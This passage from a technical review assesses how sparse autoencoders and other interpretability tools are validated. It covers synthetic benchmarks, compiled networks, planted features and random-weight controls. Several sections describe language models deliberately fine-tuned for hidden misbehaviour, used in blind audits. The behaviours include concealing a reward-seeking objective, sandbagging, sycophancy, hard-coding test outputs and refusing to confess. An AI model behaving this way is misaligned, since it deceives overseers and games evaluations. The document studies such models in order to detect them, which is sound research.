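Bhalla and colleagues then searched for groups of latents by looking for pairs that are active together, or exclude each other, more than the rest of the activity explains. The method recovered the shapes in the generated data. In Llama, it found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, which the researchers already knew about, and one they had not looked for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The tests on known shapes give some reason to take this last group seriously, but the researchers call the method a workaround, because latents that respond to several things can blur the groups.

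### Failure as evidence

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend SynthSAEBench as a lower bar than a language model. The assumptions behind SAEs hold in the benchmark but may be only partly true of language models, so an SAE that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to succeed on a language model. SAEs still fall short on SynthSAEBench even though its features are linear, so nonlinear features can't explain these failures, as people often say they do for language models.

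This is a good argument as long as the generated data are not harder in some other way. They probably are harder than the activations of large models, because their features overlap more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate that even ten trillion random directions in 6,000 dimensions would overlap less than the benchmark's features do. An SAE might therefore fail in SynthSAEBench because of interference that is weaker in a large model. A validator can check this by increasing the number of dimensions and testing again.

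The SAE also has too few latents for all the features. In *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (2026), Chanin reports training only an SAE's decoder and supplying the correct feature activations in place of an encoder. The MCC was still only about 0.87. The ideal SAE described above has the same number of latents and an MCC of 1, so a dictionary of this size can still get a perfect score. But a decoder can lower its loss by mixing in parts of the features that have no latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a real fault for new designs to fix, since SAEs for language models probably also have too few latents.

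The argument also applies only when the generated data meet the tool's assumptions. If SpaDE did badly on SynthSAEBench, that would show it is unsuited to sums of sparse directions, but it might still find clusters. To make the test a fair minimum requirement, a validator should write down what the tool assumes and generate data that meet those assumptions. The validator can then violate the assumptions one at a time and measure how quickly recovery falls.

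### Success as evidence

A good score shows that the tool and its code work under the conditions of the test, which rules out some explanations for a later failure. The test also measures how often the tool recovers features of a given frequency, strength and overlap. To apply that rate to a real network, a researcher needs to know how common such features are in the network and whether they have the same form as the generated ones.

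SynthSAEBench reproduces several results from language models, which is some evidence that it resembles real networks. For example, Matryoshka SAEs score well despite poor reconstruction, JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform similarly, and linear probes outperform SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that performance on their benchmark carries over to language models. But these results were known before they built the generator, and they included hierarchy and correlation because SAEs were known to struggle with them. Predicting a result that nobody has yet seen in language models would be a stronger test.

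Chanin has since tried something close to that. He gave the benchmark to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, asked it to improve the SAE, and let it run experiments largely on its own. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, matching the linear probes. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change came from a 2010 method for refining an SAE's first estimate of which latents should be active. A reader who had tried the same thing reported an F1 of 0.989 with a different method.

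On language models, however, the refinement method seemed to break at the setting that had worked on generated data, and at weaker settings Chanin could not distinguish a benefit from noise. He suspects that part of the improvement came from overfitting to this one generator. This is the same problem as choosing a tool by its score on a fixed list of concepts. Claude had repeatedly been shown scores calculated from the true directions, even though the SAE was never given those directions.

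Chanin plans to use a set of generators with different properties. A validator could go further and hold back some generators while choosing the tool's design, ones whose concepts have frequencies, correlations and shapes that did not influence the choice. If the tool succeeded on those, that would show it does not depend on the details of one generator. It would not show whether the tool can find what a trained network has learned, but researchers can test that more directly by planting features in a network.

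## Planting features in trained models

Generated activations come with a complete list of features, but no network computed them. For a more realistic test, researchers can put something known into a network and hide it from whoever runs the discovery tool, much as astronomers add artificial signals to telescope data. They can compile a program into a network's weights, train a network to follow a known procedure, or fine-tune a language model to have a hidden behaviour. Each method produces a more realistic network than the one before, but researchers also know less about what is inside it.

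### Compiling a program into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program, without any training, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. One example program calculates, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Each activation in the compiled network has 14 numbers. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the current letter is an "x", and one holds the fraction. Someone validating a tool on this network therefore knows every variable the tool should find and where each one is.

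The test is too easy in this form because every variable has its own dimensions and there is no superposition, so Lindner and colleagues trained a projection that compresses the activations into fewer dimensions. The network did its task about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. With 8, it mostly gave separate dimensions to the variables needed for the task and discarded the variables for irrelevant letters such as "a".

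Compression can also make the ground truth inaccurate. A compressed network that sorted numbers was almost always right, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with those of the original. It seems to have replaced a categorical code for each number's target position with a single numerical one. A tool that described this network correctly would have scored badly against the program. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

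### Training a network to follow a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted networks with known contents and ordinary-looking weights. They trained 86 small transformers to carry out circuits they had specified in advance, where a circuit is a set of connected components that does a particular job. Most of the circuits came from Tracr programs.

The researchers assign each step $v$ of a program $P$ to a component $\pi(v)$ of the network $N$. They run the network on input $b$, but replace the activation of $\pi(v)$ with its value on another input $s$. They make the same swap in the program, and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's.

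A network can pass this test while components outside the circuit do some of the work. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activation of a component $u$ outside the circuit, and penalise any departure from the correct answer $y_b$. With a further term for ordinary accuracy, training lowers:

$$\text{loss}\big(P_{v\leftarrow s}(b),\,N_{\pi(v)\leftarrow s}(b)\big) \;+\; w\,\text{loss}\big(y_b,\,N_{u\leftarrow s}(b)\big) \;+\; \text{loss}\big(y_b,\,N(b)\big)$$

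The constant $w$ sets how much the components outside the circuit matter. These components affected the output when the $w$ term was left out, but with the term included, the main networks passed every swap of both kinds on the validation data.

The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network. The benchmark also showed a difference in performance between two methods of finding circuits, which earlier tests had not shown. But the planting may have influenced that result. The method that did worse relies on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to small internal changes, and these networks had unusually small gradients. Gupta and colleagues suspect the gradients were small because the networks were trained to perfection on the swaps.

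SAEs were not tested on these networks because each network does a single task and has too few features to show superposition. The ground truth specifies which component carries a variable but not which direction within it, so it is also too coarse for evaluating SAEs.

### Hidden behaviours and blind audits

Researchers usually plant a behaviour in a full-size language model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. They call the result a model organism. They can measure how often the model shows the planted behaviour, but they don't know which features produce it. A validator can therefore test whether a tool helps someone find the behaviour, but can't measure what share of the features behind it have a corresponding latent.

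In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues used such a model in a blind auditing game. They had trained it to seek high ratings from the automatic scorer that rates a model's answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams that did not know the objective tried to find it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. SAEs were one of several techniques in the game. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting the active latents.

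This is better evidence of discovery than a rediscovery test, because nobody used a label to pick out the right latent. But it covers only one objective in one model, and the teams' success does not show how they would have done without the SAE. The same people also cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Researchers have since replaced the teams with AI agents, which can start from scratch as often as needed.

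The model in that game had something to find, so the game could not measure false alarms. If every model in a test has a planted fault, a method that flags every model gets a perfect score. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a blinded team five models to check for deliberate underperformance. In the first phase, the team wrongly flagged all three models that were not doing this.

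### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others, such as giving only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic, need a particular context. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on invented documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

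The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The researchers told it that the target had a hidden behaviour, but not what the behaviour was. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if a language model judged that any of them captured the behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

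With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many passages of plain text for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One had the target write the user's side of a conversation, and the other supplied the first words of the target's answer. None of these tools uses the model's internals. SAEs do, but they gave little benefit on any type of target.

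SAEs did help with one model, which was sceptical of attempts to regulate AI. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE had latents for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about specific policies. But with each of three other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so it is not an independent test.

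In another case, the planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returns the expected test results. The SAE had active latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A validator who recorded only the final guess would have blamed the SAE. Validators learn more by recording separately whether a relevant latent was active, whether the tool displayed it, and whether the agent acted on it.

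The scoring has two other limits. Llama already had oddities, and an agent that correctly reported one would get no credit, just as an unlisted concept counts as an error in a rediscovery test. Also, because one good guess in ten counts as success, the success rate does not measure what share of the guesses were false.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another method for bringing out hidden behaviours without knowing what triggers them. The auditor briefly trains a limited set of the model's parameters on a small, fixed dataset. The paper leaves comparisons with other auditing methods to later work.

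### Planted decision rules

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) planted exact rules in 720 small models. Each model answers yes or no to a question, such as whether to buy a car, given ten facts about the case. A randomly drawn rule that uses one to four of the facts determines the answer. An agent sees ten cases with the model's answers and has to predict the model's answers to other cases.

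The researchers trained some models to explain their true rule and others to describe a false one confidently. The rest had no training in explanation. This matters because an internal tool can seem useful when simply asking the model would have worked as well. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| What the agent gets besides the ten cases | No training in explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
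|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| SAE latents with descriptions | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each fact contributed to the answer. It helped in all three settings, while the SAE latents did not reliably help in any. Zhong and colleagues also checked whether each method's scores could separate the facts in the rule from the others. The gradient-based scores had an AUC above 0.79, and the SAE scores were at chance, about 0.50.

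The agent's task was unusually narrow because it already had the names of all ten facts and only had to work out which ones mattered and how. In the terms used earlier, the rules were unguessed but made entirely of familiar concepts. An SAE could have a good latent for every fact and still not help with this task, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs can find concepts that nobody has named.

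AuditBench and *Pando* both used existing SAEs trained on the original models. These SAEs cannot have learned features that the fine-tuning created, so the benchmarks show whether an existing SAE helps with an altered model. To measure whether an SAE can learn a planted feature, a validator should train a new one on the altered model's activations.

### Are planted features easier to find?

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may leave marks that ordinary training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this with 33 fine-tuned models in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning topic, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and averaged the differences at each of the first five tokens. Then they translated the averages into words. For a model trained on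 false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary".

An agent that had these results and could send five prompts identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best agent without them identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. Removing the average difference from the activations made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but two of the three models tested this way became better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant, left few traces or none.

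This is a serious problem for generalising from planted features to natural ones. A tool could score well by detecting the marks of fine-tuning, then fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour during ordinary training. However, the method needs the original model for comparison, so the 91% does not apply to a tool that has only the altered model.

Minder and colleagues tried mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. Adding one unrelated example for every ten on the topic greatly weakened the traces, and with equal amounts of each, the agents' average grades fell below the level that counts as finding the general aim. But the mixing also made models learn the planted facts less well, most noticeably in a small Llama model.

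Szablewski and colleagues found this remedy unreliable. They planted three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in military contexts, in 61 models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the behaviour clearly harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons and easier in two, but it made little difference in the other four.

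Two other remedies worked better. Putting the planted examples into a stage of the model's original training often made the behaviour harder to find, but this takes a lot of resources and requires the original data. Distillation takes fewer resources. Szablewski and colleagues trained a clean model of a different type on the outputs of a model that already had the behaviour. The oracle identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in distilled ones. They suggest that the clean model learns the behaviour from text in an ordinary style, without the unnatural text used to train the first model. They got little valid signal from SAEs and left them out of the main results.

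Planting can also make a feature harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, a tool that translates activations into the words they make most likely. The lens showed the planted behaviour more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Careless fine-tuning may damage a model enough to make a tool fail for reasons that would not apply to an undamaged model.

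Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking that a planted model still has the original's knowledge, conversational ability and style of reasoning. They found that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did less damage than training on examples to imitate. They also move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back towards the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

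At $q = 1$ the model keeps the full behaviour, and at $q = 0$ it is the original model. Values in between weaken the behaviour but make the model more natural. Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data arbitrarily, whereas Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. The effects seem to depend on the model and the behaviour, so a validator has to check them in each case.

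Another approach is to test the same tools on behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a model misread what a piece of code returns in 26 of 30 attempts, because the parameter names "max" and "min" suggested a range. When the parameters were renamed "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts. An agent then had to predict, from a conversation and a proposed edit, whether the edit would change the behaviour. SAEs and two other tools did not improve its predictions, although the researchers had chosen all three because they had helped in audits of planted behaviours.

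This supports the objection but doesn't settle it, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from naming a hidden behaviour. The tools' output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The tools might have failed in the same way on planted behaviours if the agent had been asked the same question about them. A cleaner comparison would use one task for both kinds of behaviour and match the behaviours for frequency.

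### Choices for the planter

Because the planting method can change the result so much, a validator should use several methods and report the recovery rate for each. If a tool finds a behaviour after direct fine-tuning but not after distillation, that difference is the most useful finding, and averaging the two rates would hide it.

Someone other than the tool's developers should choose what to plant, and the developers should not see it until they have fixed the tool's settings. Whoever runs the tool and interprets its output should not know what was planted either. When Szablewski and colleagues tested the activation oracle, one language model guessed the behaviour without being told the answer, and another, which was given the answer, graded the guess. For the logit lens, a judge who knew the behaviour looked for related words in the output. That test is easier to pass, because a few words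 about water may seem to point clearly to submarines only to someone who already knows the answer.

Blind testers can still know a lot. AuditBench's agent was told there was one behaviour to find, Taylor and colleagues' team knew the type of fault, and the agent in *Pando* had the names of all the facts a rule could use. Someone searching an ordinary model may have none of this information. The validator should state what the testers knew and limit the claim accordingly.

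The planted features should also vary in strength and frequency. In AuditBench, chat alone revealed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it revealed a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. A tool could hardly improve on chat in a test made up of behaviours like the first. The planter can easily vary strength with the merging formula, testing the same model at several values of $q$ to see where the tool stops finding the behaviour.

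The number of different planted behaviours matters more than the number of models or runs. AuditBench has 896 runs for each tool, but they cover only 14 behaviours. The runs give a precise success rate for those 14, but the rate for any other behaviour could be very different. Szablewski and colleagues' 61 models cover three behaviours, so they are much better for comparing training methods than for estimating how many hidden behaviours a tool would find.

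Some of the models should contain nothing planted. A copy fine-tuned for just as long on data without the behaviour is a better control than an unaltered copy, which a tool could tell apart from the others just because it lacks the marks of fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues used another control that takes little extra work, in which they scored the output for one behaviour as if the model had a different one. Any apparent successes then show how often the scoring counts a coincidence as a success.

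All of these choices are still limited by the planter's imagination. Someone had to describe each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours to produce the training data, so each fits into a one-line description. Zhong and colleagues drew rules at random, which produces unnamed combinations that nobody would have picked, but people still chose the parts being combined. Planting can therefore supply unguessed and unannotated concepts, but only stand-ins for unconceived ones. Fine-tuning sometimes has effects beyond its data. For example, some of the models that Minder and colleagues studied were trained on risky financial advice and also behaved badly in unrelated matters. But a planter can score a tool only on effects that somebody has noticed.

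## Checking that a score can tell a good tool from a broken one

Tests that use labelled concepts, generated data or planted features all produce a score, and a validator has to know how high that score would have been if the tool had found nothing. A null control measures this directly. The validator can break the tool, for example by fixing its latents at random, or break the network, for example by replacing its trained weights with random ones. With ground truth, the validator can also run a *positive control*, a tool built to be perfect, which should get the top score.

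### Good reconstruction with few of the features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* first tested whether good reconstruction shows that an SAE has found the features. It built each activation from about 20 of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with varying strengths. Every SAE had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, to match the data, so a wrong size or sparsity could not explain a failure.

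In one version of the data, every feature was active on 0.625% of inputs. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, which shows that the activations contained enough information to find them and that the problem was in the other SAE designs.

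In the other version, the features' frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in 100, which is closer to the long tail of rare features that researchers see in practice. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

An SAE can miss so many features and still reconstruct well because some features are active far more often than others. Feature frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activations. The rarest 57%, as large a share as TopK missed, account for about 1.4%. Learning all of those rare features would hardly improve an SAE's reconstruction. If unlisted concepts are mostly rare, explained variance is a poor measure of whether a tool has found them.

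The researchers argue that more realistic data would only be harder, because features in real networks, unlike theirs, are not independent. But their data were already unusually hard in another way. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's nearest neighbour typically has a similarity of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. The recovery rates therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for language models. The gap between explained variance and recovery is the more general finding.

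### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Nobody can count recovered features in a real language model, so the same researchers broke SAEs on purpose and checked whether the usual scores fell. They made three kinds of broken SAE:

- A *Frozen Decoder* SAE keeps random directions throughout training, and only its encoder learns.
- A *Frozen Encoder* SAE keeps random encoder directions, which largely fix when each latent is active. It learns only the thresholds and the decoder.
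- A *Soft-Frozen Decoder* SAE may adjust its decoder directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft version came from an observation about ordinary training. After 5% of the training steps, most of one SAE's directions had barely moved, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

The headline results compare a trained SAE with two different broken ones on three scores. In interpretability, the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. For this score, a language model described each of 200 latents, and another model used the descriptions to predict which texts activate each latent; the score is the accuracy of those predictions. In probing with one latent, the Frozen Decoder scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. In causal editing, measured by SAEBench's RAVEL test, the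 Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72.

The full results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs, look less like a tie:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
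| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No broken SAE matches the trained one on every score. But a single broken SAE with a good score is enough to show that the score alone can't establish that an SAE works, so when testing this, it is legitimate to pick the best broken SAE for each score. Doing so would not show that random SAEs are as good as trained ones overall.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.09. The researchers calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within any latent's permitted range, but a latent can still move much closer to it. When they raised the minimum similarity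 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell only to 0.681. With fixed directions it was about 0.55. So on this layer, the causal editing score does depend on whether the directions are random.

On the other layers tested, the score barely separates the trained SAE from the Frozen Decoder control. On a later layer of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the control scored 0.493. On a layer of Llama-3-8B, the scores were 0.533 and 0.491. A validator who had run the control only on the first layer would have trusted the score too much.

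The Frozen Decoder is a weak control for probing because its encoder is trained, and probing uses only the encoder's output. The Frozen Encoder, whose encoder directions are random, is a fairer test. It scored 0.638, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so it kept about 62% of the trained SAE's margin over guessing.

The researchers compared a trained SAE with a broken one 30 times for each score, across two models, three layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at one-latent probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Three runs per SAE are too few to show that the remaining pairs are equal. The scores do reflect training, but the margins are small, and readers can't see this when a paper reports only the trained SAE's score.

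### The best of 65,000 coin flips

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the high probing scores partly to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. Such matches can arise in two ways, and testing on new data rules out only one of them.

Suppose an SAE has 65,000 latents, each of which is active or inactive at random, like a coin flip. A validator has 200 labelled examples, half with the concept, and picks the latent that agrees with the labels most often. Let $X$ be the number of examples one latent gets right. On average it is 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 130 would be a remarkable result for a latent chosen in advance. With 65,000 latents to choose from, the expected number that do at least this well is:

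$$65{,}000 \times P(X \ge 130) \approx 65{,}000 \times 0.0000133 \approx 0.9$$

The best latent will therefore typically score about 0.65 without containing any information. With only 50 examples it would score about 0.80, and with 2,000 about 0.55. The chosen latent's expected score falls to 0.50 if the validator tests it on examples that weren't used to choose it.

SAEBench's probing test uses separate test examples, so coin-flip luck cannot explain the Frozen Encoder's 0.638. But a random direction can also overlap by chance with a real concept's direction, and that overlap persists however much new data the validator collects. Suppose activations with and without a concept are 10 standard deviations apart along the concept's direction, and each group varies equally in all directions. Along a random direction with a cosine similarity of 0.09 to the concept's direction, the groups are 0.9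 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them sorts 67% of inputs correctly.

This 67% reflects real information about the concept that the SAE did not learn. Testing on held-out data cannot distinguish it from information the SAE did learn, so a validator needs to run a random SAE of the same size through the same selection procedure and measure how well its best latent does.

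### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested an intact tool on broken networks. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Some random versions kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token before the first layer, while others had random embeddings too. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token produced a different input each time.

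They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and they tested whether a language model could use the description to recognise the tokens that activate it. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The scores separated trained from random networks better when the models were small. The SAEs also reconstructed activations from random networks about as well as those from trained ones.

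The latents from random networks did respond to something. In one random version of the largest model, a latent was active on the word "trainers", and in another a latent was active on "small". The network needs no training for this because the words are already in its input. If an activation is a sum of feature directions $d_i$ with strengths $z_i$, multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives:

$$W\sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)$$

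The result is a sum of new directions with the same strengths, so an SAE can still find the features. Real layers do more than one multiplication. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make activations sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open how much each effect contributes.

Whether this is a problem depends on the claim being tested. If someone uses an SAE to find concepts in text, finding "trainers" is not an error, because it is a real property of the text. But if the claim is that the latents represent something the network learned, a good interpretability score is weak evidence. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in untrained ones.

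They also found that trained and random networks differed in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from early to late layers in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random networks. The noise control also had a consistently high spread, so spread alone does not measure quality. But only the trained network had latents that were active on many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions.

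### Why the control worked for chess

In the board-game tests described earlier, chess coverage was 0.48 with a trained network but only 0.11 with an untrained, random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference between chess and language comes from the data. In language, a concept such as "serendipitous" appears rarely, and this sparsity probably corresponds to meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

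That may be part of the explanation, but the scoring rule probably matters more. The transcripts list only moves, so a network has to infer where the pieces are. Karvonen and colleagues gave credit only for properties of the board. They noticed that many latents responded to surface details, such as particular tokens, and gave them no credit. Under an interpretability score, these latents would have counted as successes, since "active on this token" is an easy description to write and check.

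The size of the networks could also have contributed. The board-game networks had eight layers and 512 dimensions, and Heap and colleagues found larger gaps in smaller models. Scoring the untrained chess network's latents for interpretability could help decide between the explanations. If they scored well, the scoring rule would be the main reason the two studies disagree.

Labelled concepts make a better test when the input does not already show them. Simple word counts did well in AxBench, which shows that many concepts in text benchmarks can be detected from the words alone. A high score on such concepts shows that a tool can recover what was already in the words, and a random network may preserve that equally well.

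### Three checks on SAEBench

Few common scores had been tested with controls like these together, and researchers choose SAE designs by small differences in those scores. Chanin therefore audited the SAEBench scores meant to measure general quality. He checked whether each score stays the same when rerun, rises as an SAE trains, and agrees with ground truth.

For the reruns, he scored the same SAE, with about 65,000 latents, five times with different random seeds. If two SAEs are scored once each and the standard deviation between reruns is $s$, their scores must differ by more than about $3.93s$ for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. The multiplier is large partly because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$.

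| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing on SAEBench's original datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing, overall | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Kantamneni and colleagues collected the 113 tasks. Using more tasks and fitting the classifiers more carefully cut the smallest reliable difference to about a ninth of its earlier size. The trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder, one of the broken SAEs described above, differed by 0.029 on that kind of test. This is less than the 0.035 threshold for the original datasets, so a single run of each could not have told them apart. Chanin's thresholds come from one SAE, and the noise can be nearly twice as large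 on another.

Rerunning a score on a fixed SAE also misses the random variation between training runs. Chanin trained four close variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. Of 34 scores, only seven differed between variants by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of those were basic measures such as reconstruction error, and the other three were two versions of the 113-task probing test and the overall causal editing score. The scores tended to agree when ranking four SAEs of very different kinds, with an average correlation of 0.44, but the average was only 0.08 for the close variants. A small improvement on one of these scores from a single training run may therefore be due to chance.

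For the training check, Chanin saved each of the four very different SAEs at 28 points over 1.5 billion tokens of training. Most scores rose during training, but spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, which measure how switching off latents affects classifiers, fell when many latents were switched off. With the standard setting of 10 latents, spurious correlation removal still fell for two of the four SAEs.

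Chanin takes a falling score as a sign that the score is faulty. This assumes that training makes an SAE better, but training can also teach an SAE the absorption fault described earlier. If that outweighs the gains, a good score should fall, so the training check alone can't show that a score is faulty.

The comparison with ground truth is harder to dismiss. Chanin used 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity, with the ideal SAE described earlier as a positive control. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked this perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained SAEs. Only the positive control revealed this problem, because among the trained SAEs alone the score had a respectable rank correlation of 0.65 with MCC, the average similarity between matched latents and features. With 500 latents switched off, the correlation was −0.64,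 so better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

The evidence on targeted probe perturbation is less consistent. Its correlation with MCC was about zero at the standard setting and 0.60 with 500 latents, although the score fell during training at the latter setting. The correlation was even higher, at 0.71, when the test used features that the SAEs were too small to include, so the score there probably does not measure how well an SAE has isolated the features in the test. Chanin recommends using neither score.

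### How far the result for sparse probing goes

Sparse probing did much better, and this is the strongest evidence that scoring an SAE against labels can measure how well it recovers features. Chanin created 92 tasks from the known features. Some asked whether a single feature was active. Others combined two or three features, since a concept people would label, such as "the letter L", may correspond to separate features for the capital and the small letter. These are the rank correlations with MCC across the 35 SAEs:

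| Features in the task | One latent | Four latents | Sixteen latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Several common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Common and rare features together | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Several rare features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

"Common" here means among the 4,096 most frequent features, the same number as the SAEs have latents. Chanin includes the rare features as a negative control because he assumes the SAEs have no room for them, so a probing score on them should not reflect quality. The results for rare features also give people looking for unlisted concepts a reason for caution. Labels for common features revealed which SAEs represented their best-matched features well, but those best-matched features are likely to be mostly common too. The experiment does not show that such labels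 can identify the SAE best at finding rare features.

Even the lack of correlation for rare features depends on the data. When Chanin used generators with more frequent features or more variable strengths, the correlation for single features outside the top 4,096 rose to about 0.7. He suggests that classifiers could then detect those features through correlated latents. This is a limited comparison, with five newly trained SAEs for each generator, but it means a good probing score for a concept doesn't guarantee that the SAE has a latent for it.

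Sparse probing also stops distinguishing SAEs once they are fairly good. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on the single common features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The score can stay high even when latents are active too often, because the classifier can set its own threshold. Its correlation with F1, which penalises such latents, was 0.31 for single common features with one latent and −0.22 with 16.

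A test on a real language model exposed another blind spot. Chanin took an SAE for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent kept its activity but received some other latent's direction. He also made an SAE with random weights and the same average number of active latents:

| SAE | Probing, five latents | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
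| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

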